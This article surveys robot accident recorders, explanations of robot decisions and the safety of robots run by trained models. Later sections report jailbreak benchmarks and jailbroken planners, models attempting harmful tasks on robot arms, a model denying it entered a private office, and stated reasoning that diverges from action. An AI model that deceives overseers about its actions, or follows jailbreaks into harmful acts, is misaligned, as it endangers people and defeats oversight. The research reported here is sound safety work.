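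### A fatal crash in Florida

In May 2016 a Tesla travelling on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash. On a clear, dry afternoon, the car struck the lorry at 74 miles per hour without stopping, lost power to its wheels, coasted 297 feet off the road and broke a pole.

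The most important evidence was about the minutes before the crash. According to the Board's final report in 2017, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, during which the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. No witness could have supplied those figures. Because of them, investigators also examined how Autopilot let a driver stop paying attention, as well as why it failed to detect the lorry.

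The Board got this far with Tesla's help. The company was guarded at first but later cooperated enthusiastically, and one of its engineers, a former crash investigator, joined the Board's team to extract and interpret the data. This worked well, but it meant that investigators relied on a manufacturer to read the evidence about its own product. A local police force would have had much less influence over the company than a federal agency. Robohub describes a hypothetical case like this, in which a driverless car kills a girl on a bicycle and the police don't know whether they will be able to get the car's data or understand it.

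Bremner and colleagues criticise car companies for letting only their own experts see such data. They argue that outside scrutiny matters more than fears about liability.

### Learning or blame

An accident investigation can aim to prevent future accidents or to decide who should pay for the one that happened. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) aims at prevention, with a framework for establishing what happened, why it happened and what would stop it happening again. In aviation, information that safety investigators collect about major accidents may be used only to improve safety, because pilots and engineers will speak less openly if their words could be used in court.

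This doesn't fit easily with the 2017 argument, which named accountability and responsibility among the recorder's purposes. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records for systems in which several AI agents act for different parties, and it would use the same record for both. It describes its system as the successor to the ethical black box and includes a calculation of how much each party contributed to the harm.

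Using one log for both purposes seems defensible, because a recorder stores the same data regardless of how it will be used. Testimony needs protection because people such as pilots may otherwise keep quiet out of fear. But manufacturers decide what the recorder stores, and if most fields are optional and logs can be used against them, they will be tempted to leave those fields empty. So the more weight courts give a log, the more important it is for the law to specify its contents.

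Gaps in the log can also shift the blame. Winfield and colleagues mention research on "moral crumple zones", where a human operator takes the blame for a failure they only partly controlled. If a car records every second of a driver's inattention but not why its software did not respond to a lorry, the driver's mistake is much easier to prove than the software's.

### What the law requires

EU law now requires several kinds of record, though none asks for everything the 2019 robot kept.

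- **The AI Act.** High-risk systems must record events automatically (Article 12), and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a manufacturer should check the dates currently in force.
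- **The Machinery Regulation.** This is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy must record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. A robot whose rules never change, like the one in Bristol, might fall outside this duty.
- **The revised Product Liability Directive.** This covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.
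- **Rules for vehicles.** All new cars in the EU have needed an event data recorder since July 2024. It stores data such as speed and braking around a crash, in anonymous form. Under UN Regulation 157, cars with automated lane keeping must also record when the system was switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to an ethical black box because it covers the decision process. But the data is only for showing a national authority that the machine meets the rules, so it is little use to the grandmother's family. The liability directive would help them more because it gives manufacturers a reason to hand over the log, although that doesn't help if the robot never recorded the relevant data. The vehicle rules require a record of whether the driver or the software was in control, but not of why the software braked or carried on.

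### Who may read the log

A care robot's recorder could hold pictures of someone's bedroom and recordings of what she says to her doctor. Data from newer robots is more sensitive because, as Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues point out, these robots can produce detailed accounts of other people's behaviour as well as their own. An insurer, a suspicious relative or a court in a divorce case might want to read these records. The 2022 draft has no rules on access. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *RoAD*, a project on data from automated vehicles, set out to study these questions, including whether the public would accept such recorders.

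The robot could reduce the problem by keeping its reasoning for longer than its pictures. If each decision takes up a kilobyte and the robot makes one every second, a day's decisions fill about 86 megabytes. The 32-gigabyte card that would hold 12 days of pictures could then hold a year of decisions. The robot could delete its pictures after a few days unless someone reported an accident. The log would still need protection, because a belief such as "the user is undressed" is private even without a photograph. Investigators who arrived after the pictures were deleted could follow the robot's reasoning but couldn't check whether its beliefs were true.

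A well-known way to detect tampering is to store with each record a cryptographic hash, a code that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the data. The recorder calculates each hash from the new record and the previous hash, so anyone who changes an old record must recalculate its hash and every later one to hide the change. A manufacturer that controlled the whole recorder could do this, so the robot should regularly send its latest hash to someone independent. The hash reveals nothing about the person at home, and the recordings can stay in the house until an investigator has a good reason to ask for them.

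## Explaining decisions to the people affected

Someone whose path a robot has just blocked wants an immediate explanation of a sentence or two, whereas an investigator may have days to study the robot's log.

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) show in *The “Why did you do that?” Button* how a log differs from an explanation. They extended a programming system for BDI agents so that it records each step of a program's reasoning and prints the record in English. One excerpt takes seven entries to show that a robot has adopted the goal of holding some rubble. An engineer looking for a bug might need all seven, but someone who asks why the robot lifted the rubble needs only the few events that led to it, which may be scattered across the log.

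An explanation is a selection from the log, made for a particular reader and question, so it can include only what the robot has recorded. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collects questions that people have for household robots, partly so that developers know which data the robots need to keep.

### One rescue, four explanations

In the fourth NAO trial, the robot put off an order to walk to A, the dangerous object, so that it could stop the person heading there. With the invented distances used earlier, four people might need these explanations:

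| Who asks | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The patient it stopped | "You were walking towards something dangerous, and I assumed you didn't know. I got in your way to stop you. I'll carry out your order now." |
| A bystander | "I blocked her path on purpose, because she was heading for something dangerous." |
| An engineer | Walking to A or B would have left the person 0.5 m from danger, below the 1.5 m threshold, so the planner ran. Meeting point i2 beat A, B and i3 on human safety, and i1 on obedience. |
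| An investigator | The engineer's explanation, plus the time of each step, the camera data behind each belief, the software version, and a list of what the designers assumed about the person. |

The explanation for the bystander leaves out the patient's order to her robot because that order is private. The patient's own explanation includes the assumption about what she knew, since she is most likely to dispute that part. If she is an electrician on her way to repair A, the assumption is wrong and she can correct it.

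### Why this and not that

People who ask "why did you do that?" often have an alternative in mind. Researchers call the alternative a foil, and an explanation that addresses it contrastive. The same rescue needs a different answer for each foil:

- **Why did you stop me instead of going to A?** Going to A would have left you half a metre from danger. Stopping you at i2 kept you 1.6 metres away.
- **Why didn't you stop me sooner, at i1?** Both places were far enough from danger, and i2 was closer to where you had ordered me to go.
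- **Why didn't you just shout?** I can only choose between places to walk to.

Ranked rules make the first two answers easy to generate, because the program only has to find the first line of the ranking where the two options differ. With a weighted sum, it would have to explain every score and weight. The answers can also reveal things people dislike. From the second, the patient learns that the robot let her get 30 cm closer to danger so that it could stay nearer its destination.

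The third answer is harder to generate because shouting was never an option, so the log contains no comparison in which the robot rejected it. The program would have to check whether shouting is on a list of everything the robot can do.

### Tracing an action back to its reasons

The button that Koeman and colleagues built explains an action by working backwards through the record. It finds the most recent plan that included the action, then reports the event that triggered the plan and the beliefs that allowed it. The user can then click on a belief to see where it came from. The robot may have perceived it, added it while carrying out another plan, or held it from the start. Since a robot can work on several goals at once, each task has a number so that the program doesn't explain one task with the reasons for another.

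A dictionary written for each application turns the program's terms into English. Koeman and colleagues tried this with a drone that chooses a route between the legs of an oil rig. The drone's developers thought the explanations would help its operators, but no operators tested them. Koeman's team also logged a small robot running a program written with a version of BDIPython, the library used for the 2019 rescue robot, but produced no explanations from the log because the explanation method covers only the GWENDOLEN language.

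A user who clicks through a robot's explanation may have to read many correct beliefs before finding the surprising one. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) presents a dialogue for finding where the person and the robot disagree. In one example, a robot stops at a waypoint and a person asks why it didn't move on. The robot asks why it should have. The person names the plan she expected and its three conditions: the robot was at the waypoint, it had a goal to move on, and the ground was safe. The robot agrees with the first two but replies that it had perceived the ground becoming unsafe.

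In another example, a robot inspects waste barrels when a person expected it to inspect the walls. The robot's information matches the person's, but the person thought the walls had priority, while the robot's program ranks the two tasks equally. An ordinary list of the robot's beliefs would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

Dennis and Oren prove that every such conversation ends. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some conversation will trace the disagreement to a missing plan, a priority or something one of them perceived. The proof assumes that the person never forgets a fact or misapplies a rule. In the examples, a second program played the human. Dennis and Oren picked these short conversations from many that their software generated, some full of digressions.

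Neither method would help the electrician much. The assumption that people don't know about the danger is built into the rescue robot's simulation and isn't among the agent's beliefs. Tracing the decision back would end at a predicted distance of half a metre, with no explanation of the prediction. The designers would have to record the simulation's assumptions as beliefs before she could question them.

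### A contrastive explanation, step by step

In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari describe an algorithm that uses a log and the agent's plans to answer "why this and not that?" In their main example, a household robot goes to fetch its owner a beer but orders five online instead, and the owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge.

1. **Find the plan behind the action.** The robot orders beer if its owner wants one, it is at the fridge, and no beer is available there.
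2. **Find a plan that would have produced the foil.** The robot takes a beer if its owner wants one, it is at the fridge, it isn't already holding a beer, and one is available. If several plans would produce the foil, the program picks the one whose conditions are most similar to those in step 1.
3. **Remove the conditions that both plans share.** Two conditions remain from the second plan: that the robot isn't holding a beer and that one is available.
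4. **Search the log backwards for the last event that made each remaining condition false.** The robot wasn't holding a beer, so that condition was met and drops out. The other became false when the robot reached the fridge and found no beer.

The robot ordered beer because it had just seen that the fridge was empty. Davies and Esfandiari list only the availability of beer at step 3. Their formula leaves both conditions, but the result is the same.

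The last event before a decision isn't always a useful explanation. In another test, a self-driving car turns left instead of right, and the algorithm finds that the car had dropped "right" as its chosen route. A passenger would learn very little from that. The car changed its route because of a traffic warning earlier in the log, but the algorithm can trace the decision back to that warning only if the log links each change of belief to the plan that caused it.

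The algorithm also can't explain the rescue. It looks for a condition that made the foil impossible, but the rescue robot could have walked to A and rejected it because another option ranked higher. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this limit and say that the log would need to record why the agent preferred one available plan to another. The 2019 robot's log does contain such comparisons between options.

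### Justifying a choice between conflicting norms

When two norms conflict, an explanation has to state which one took priority and what the alternative would have involved. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, use the example of a robot sent to a shop for a pair of glasses and a watch, with enough money for only one. It has two rules, written in temporal logic, where **G** means "always", **F** means "eventually" and *o* is any item for sale:

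- **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*)): never leave with an item you haven't bought.
- **F** (leave ∧ holding(*o*)): leave with every item.

The severity of a violation is the number of items that break the rule. The rule against stealing has higher priority, so no number of missing items can justify a theft.

| Course of action | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
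| Buy the watch and take the glasses without paying | 1 | 0 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |

The robot buys the glasses. If someone asks why it didn't bring everything, the program works out a course of action in which the robot does, compares it with what the robot did, and answers that bringing everything would have broken a more important rule. If someone asks why the robot bought the glasses, the program finds that buying the watch would have been just as good, and reports this. It can also reply that the question is based on a false assumption, or that what the person wanted was impossible.

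This form of explanation suits the rescue, where the robot could say, "I could have gone straight to A, but that would have broken a more important rule, because you would have come to harm." This shows the patient that the robot registered her order but gave priority to keeping her from harm.

Kasenberg and colleagues asked people to compare the program's answers with simpler versions. The full answers did better on intelligibility, on people's understanding of how the robot worked, and on their trust that the robot followed norms in a principled way.

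But the program assumes that the robot always makes the best choice under its rules. If a bug made the robot choose badly, the program could not report that the alternative was better. It also assumes that each action has one certain result. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) resolves conflicts when results are uncertain by having the agent obey as many important norms as it can at the lowest cost. A justification would then have to include probabilities, which are harder to put in a sentence.

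### Grading the robot under IEEE 7001

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems called IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield chaired the group that wrote it. The standard distinguishes five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system gets a separate grade for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The standard doesn't set one pass mark, so designers can choose a target for each group according to the risks.

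For users, the levels run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets | The 2019 robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example situations | None described |
| 2 | Interactive training | None described |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest action, on request | The log has the material, but there is no button |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The simulation could help, but users can't question it |
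| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user | None |

An assessor would probably give the robot 0 for transparency to users. That isn't surprising for a laboratory prototype, but it shows that a robot can have very transparent reasoning and still explain nothing to its user. The obvious improvements would be a good manual and a version of the button that Koeman and colleagues built. Bystanders would get no explanation either. The robot would do much better with investigators, because its recorder stores the reasons for each decision, and certifiers could examine the model-checking results.

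The standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. IEEE can revise it, so an assessor should confirm which edition is current. A high grade mainly shows that the robot offers a certain kind of explanation, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it.

### What explanations do to people

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether shorter, contrastive answers help. In his example, an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it picked up the card has six parts, including that Ann wasn't in her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it used its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer needs only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated programs, contrastive explanations stayed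 about the same length even as the full ones grew beyond ten parts.

Winikoff then ran an online survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants read three scenarios for each machine, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. He analysed 104 responses, about 35 per group.

- **Trust.** On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, against 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation.
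- **Understanding.** Participants with contrastive explanations rated their own understanding higher in only one of the six scenarios.
- **Confidence that the machine had acted correctly.** In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident than people who read none.
- **Preference.** People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, with no significant preference in the last two.

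In one scenario where people preferred the full version, the contrastive answer explained why the robot turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't expected the robot to toss the pancake, and the answer left out the more useful fact that the pancake was ready to turn. He recommends letting users state the alternative themselves.

The results on trust are suggestive but not strong. Winikoff removed 27 people because their answers to two sets of trust questions didn't match, which is risky in a study that measures trust. The drone result was also only just significant (*p* = 0.042), in a study that ran many tests. Participants only read about the pancake robot, which is very different from having a robot step in front of them.

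Explanations can also be too short. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) found evidence that a single reason was not enough, and that people particularly liked explanations that included the agent's preferences. Telling the rescued patient "you were in danger" is probably too little, because she also needs to know that the robot ranks her safety above her orders.

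Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. However, people who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This is a good reason to give such explanations to witnesses and investigators as well as users.

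### Trust the robot hasn't earned

Winikoff treats higher trust as a benefit because the machines in his scenarios were trustworthy. If a machine is faulty, an explanation that raises trust is harmful. His survey can't show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a faulty robot.

A study of another AI system suggests that explaining a robot's decisions could make people trust it too much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people answer questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct. People can also trust robots too much without any explanation. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire alarm, and all 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

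Explanations don't always make people more likely to follow a system's recommendation. Winikoff cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to do so. But a rule-based robot could easily mislead people, because it can give an accurate and logical account of its reasoning even when its cameras have misidentified A as B.

One remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs for this with 199 participants, including one that had people make their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. Nobody can stop to do this during a rescue, but an investigator could write down a first view of the accident before reading the robot's reasons.

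The explanation would probably help the patient more if it included something she could check. "I saw you walking towards the cooker, and I assumed you didn't know it was on" makes two claims she can test against what she knows. "I acted to keep you safe" offers nothing to check, and the robot could say it just as easily after a mistake. Researchers could compare the two kinds of explanation by including faulty robots in their experiments and measuring whether people's trust in those robots falls.

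## Robots controlled by trained models

The ethical layers described so far compare named options using hand-written rules. Many current robots instead run on trained models, which are neural networks that have learned their behaviour from examples. An engineer can't open such a model and find the line of code that ranks a person's safety above an order.

Robots use trained models at two levels. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs motor commands. A language-model planner splits a longer request into steps and passes them to the vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind's robots use both. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2, which observes the room, works out the steps, has the action model carry them out and tracks progress.

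An ethical layer could still sit between the planner and the action model. The planner writes its steps in words, so a separate program can read each one and flag a problem before the robot moves. The action model has no named options. If someone headed for a hole while the robot was carrying a cup across the room, the model would turn images directly into leg movements, with no intermediate step labelled "walk to the meeting point".

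### What these robots can do in late 2026

Action models are now good enough for some factory work. Google DeepMind released its latest in November 2026, and Parada calls it the company's most capable model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In a pilot for Mercedes-Benz, the system picked and packed parts with a 96% success rate, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

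General-purpose language models can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

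Rankings differ on whether general models have overtaken specialised ones. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts two language models at the top of its index, ahead of every system designed for robots. In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, four leading language models did better than specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one specialised system at jobs such as opening doors and pouring, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). In one test, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to hold the handles.

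None of these scores measures ethical choice. The pace of new releases also makes such robots hard to assess. Nine of the top ten systems in the November ranking of Playground's index had come out in the previous three months, so a safety evaluation finished in July would have covered at most one of them.

### Rules in plain English

Asimov's laws are in English, and in 2009 roboticists gave that as the reason they couldn't program them. A language model can simply read them. A robot constitution is a list of such rules in ordinary language, which engineers put in front of every request the model receives. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had a model write the rules as well:

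1. They started from ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing cameras.
2. A model suggested a way to make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator edited the picture.
3. The model invented situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions, and wrote rules against the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
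4. Software merged the rules into one list, skipping any that repeated or conflicted with a rule already there.
5. The model then looked for cases where a rule gave the wrong answer, and amended it. Asimov's first law, for example, could forbid life-saving surgery because a surgeon has to injure the patient, so the amended version talks about minimising harm.

Here software writes the norms and people review them, whereas with SLEEC rules stakeholders write the norms and software looks for defects. Sermanet and colleagues insist on human review, but their highest-scoring constitution runs to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, which they concede is very long for people to read and analyse.

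The merging step doesn't catch every conflict either. One of the shorter constitutions requires the robot to activate emergency systems without hesitation when a situation becomes unsafe, but also to obtain consent before performing any action. These rules conflict when someone is lying unconscious on the floor, which is the fault the ALMI team had to repair. A language model would probably produce the common-sense response, which is to call for help. But nobody has specified that response, and the model might not produce it next time.

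### Scores with and without a constitution

The same paper introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark for what it calls semantic safety, which means respecting common-sense limits that are too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Some questions use the edited pictures, and others come from US hospital reports of injuries in 2023 or dilemmas in science fiction. The model has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates that constitution. The score is the share of its answers that match a set of 1,140 human judgements.

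The researchers also ran an "adversary" condition, in which they told the model to swap good and bad but still to obey any constitution it had. All these results are for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
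| "Good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline result is 84.3% with a constitution, against 58.6% without one. Over nine-tenths of that gap comes from the adversary condition, where the model is instructed to answer wrongly and, without a constitution, has no instructions to counter this. In normal use the gain is about four points, slightly less than the gain from a short text about what a good person would do. Even those four points probably overstate the benefit, because the constitution was the best of 339 compared, so its score will be partly luck, and because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question.

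Long, specific constitutions seem useful if someone has tampered with the model. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" works even for a model that has good and bad reversed. Amending the rules is less reliable. It improved many of the generated constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse in both conditions.

In a live test over a video call, a model with a constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, on the grounds that bananas are fragile.

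### Newer tests, and what happens on a real arm

Google DeepMind has extended ASIMOV several times. Hernández Dalas (2025) reports in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 enables agentic experiences, explains Google DeepMind* that a September 2025 upgrade added video and better coverage of rare cases, and that letting the model reason first improved its understanding of safety. ASIMOV-Agentic, which followed in July 2026, tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. Parada's announcement of ASIMOV-Agentic gives no scores.

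The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026. EconoTimes reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. At that rate, one attack in 200 succeeds. If the attempts were independent, someone who made 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In September 2026, the RoboHarm benchmark showed that tricks may be unnecessary. It gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 control of real robot arms and asked them directly to do five dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, with 20 from one model refusing one task and only two in the other 280 trials. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) must be counting differently, since 22 refusals would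 mean attempts in at most 93% of trials if each one ended the attempt.

One task was to stab a baby doll. A model that could tell it was a doll might reasonably think nobody would get hurt. The OpenAI and Anthropic models also attempted to mix bleach with other chemicals, which can't be excused in the same way.

Models that give good answers in writing can still behave badly when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this does not estimate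 a real-world rate. But a good score on written questions, which make up much of ASIMOV, is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it controls a robot.

### Acting when nobody has asked

ASIMOV's main question always starts from an instruction, so it tests whether a model would veto that instruction. A model could answer every such question correctly and still do nothing as someone walks into a hole. Even the generated constitution with a rule about being proactive limits that rule to issues "related to my tasks".

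Some newer tests get closer to the proactive requirement. Jindal and colleagues asked models when a robot should step in to prevent an accident, and ASIMOV-Agentic gives credit for calling a person. But much of the published safety work is still about when a robot should stop or not act. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planner halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. This is sensible when the robot might hit someone, but it would be the wrong response if the person were falling and needed the robot to catch them.

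One clear advantage of trained planners over the 2019 planner is that they can suggest shouting, switching off the cooker or fetching a neighbour. But it is difficult to get them to detect that help is needed, as Yang and colleagues found when they didn't specify what ProAgent should look for.

### Do the stated reasons match the action?

A rule-based robot can explain a choice by tracing the rules it ran, while a robot controlled by a trained model can write out its reasoning before it acts, called a chain of thought. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an action model trained to write down its plan, the current step, the movement needed and the positions of objects before choosing each action. Its success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose by 28 percentage points. People could also correct the robot's behaviour by correcting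 its reasoning in ordinary language, so the text had at least some influence on the action.

The text is useful as an explanation only if it matches the robot's action and helps cause it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls a failure of either kind "reasoning-action misalignment". A robot might write a sensible plan and then do something else, or do the right thing for reasons other than the ones it gives. The second failure is harder to spot because the robot's action is still right.

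*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first failure, in which an action model can write a correct plan but produce movements that don't carry it out. The system generates several movements, simulates each one and picks the one whose outcome best fits the written plan. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combine several behaviours. It makes the written plan a better guide to what the robot will do, but it can't help if the plan is bad.

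It is less clear whether the text causes the action. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) tested models that learned from written reasoning during training but wrote none while working. These models did significantly better than models that had never seen reasoning, so some of the benefit comes from what the network learns, not from the text it writes as it acts. But models made better use of what they had learned when they could refer back to their written reasoning, so the text also helps.

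A direct test would be to change the text and see whether the action changes. Suppose a robot writes "she is walking towards the hole" and steps into her path. An engineer could replace the sentence with "she is standing still" and rerun the same moment in simulation. If the robot still blocks her, the original sentence wasn't the reason, or at least wasn't a necessary one.

The order of the text also matters. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model's answer first gives the verdict that this violates the constitution, then the reason and the rule number. If the model wrote its answer in that order, the reason and the citation came too late to influence the verdict, though the reason may still be a good one. In the 2019 robot, by contrast, the explanation shows the line of the ranking that decided the choice.

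A model's later statements to people can be worse. In tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. A time-stamped record of the robot's position would show that the denial was false, so trained robots need an independent recorder even more than rule-based ones. Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable record of how frontier models reach their answers.

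### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by studying a network's internal activity instead of its words. One method is a probe, a small program trained to detect a particular fact from that activity. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on OpenVLA, an open model. The probes identified how objects were arranged and what action was under way with over 90% accuracy at most layers of the network. The researchers connected the probes to a rule-based system that could monitor the robot's state as it worked.

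Probes are promising for anyone who wants to keep BDI-style beliefs, because they turn a network's hidden activity into statements such as "the bowl is on the plate". But a probe only shows that the information is present in the network, which might never use it.

To show that a feature inside a model affects what a robot does, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the robot acts differently. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found internal directions connected with ideas such as speed. Strengthening these directions while the model was running changed how the robot moved, both in simulation and on a real arm. This is better evidence of what causes the robot's movements than any explanation the robot could write about itself.

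However, speed and the position of a bowl are much simpler than "she doesn't know about the hole". A useful monitor for the rescue would have to find something like the latter in the network and show that the robot acts on it.

### What a check around the planner can prove

Researchers at Penn Engineering, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argue that efforts to align AI with human values are falling "dangerously short" in robots, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). If the model's judgement isn't dependable, engineers can add a separate check on it.

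The simplest way to check a robot's model is with a second model. Sermanet and colleagues took seven driving commands, such as hitting a pedestrian, that an earlier project had obtained by jailbreaking a robot's model, and asked a second model whether to allow them. The second model rejected five with no constitution or special prompting, and all seven when it was told to reason step by step and reminded that the situation was real. With one constitution, it rejected all seven without either prompt. But all seven commands were harmful, so a checker that refused everything would also have scored 100%. The test also assumes that nobody has jailbroken the second model.

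A rule-based check can offer more. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, has two stages. In the first, a language model that the user can't talk to reads general safety rules and the robot's map, and turns them into precise constraints in temporal logic. For example, if the rules forbid blocking emergency exits and the map shows one in the corridor, the constraint could be:

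**G** ¬park(corridor_exit)

This means the robot never parks there. In the second stage, ordinary software compares the planner's proposal with the constraints. If they conflict, it builds a plan that satisfies the constraints and stays as close as possible to the proposal. In tests with jailbroken planners, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without making the robot worse at safe tasks.

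One can prove that every plan leaving the second stage satisfies the constraints. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, just as the 2019 model check didn't depend on how the simulation produced its comparisons. An engineer could replace the planner with a newer model and the proof would still hold, which is an advantage when the best models change so quickly.

The proof doesn't cover the first stage, where a trained model interprets the rules for the building. If the map lacks the exit, or the model omits the constraint, the robot can park in front of the exit even though the proof is valid. SLEEC@run.time avoids this risk because people write its rules in full, but they then have to foresee the situations the robot will face. The neuro-symbolic governor for robot arms uses a trained model for the whole judgement, so a proof could cover very little of it.

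Checking a robot's plans doesn't show how it will carry them out. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* gives the example of a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps and crushes them. If it made the same mistake with someone's wrist while helping her up, it would seriously injure her even though the plan was acceptable. Preventing this requires limits on force and speed in the hardware or the motor controller, where no model can override them.

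Azaiez and colleagues found that papers on verifying robots with learned components used much the same mix of formal methods as papers on verifying other robots.

### Formal Raising: what it proves and what it proposes

The checks above do not change the trained model. *Formal Raising*, published in October 2026, proposes using formal rules while the model is still learning. It builds on "model raising", the idea that training should include values from the start instead of adding them at the end.

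The part that exists is a small program in the language C. It receives a list of possible actions, each with yes-or-no labels such as "endangers human life" or "deliberate lie". Every property has a priority. For an action *a*, let V(*a*) be the number of properties it violates at a given priority level. The program starts at the highest level and moves down until it finds one where two actions differ. There,

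*a* is better than *b* if V(*a*) < V(*b*)

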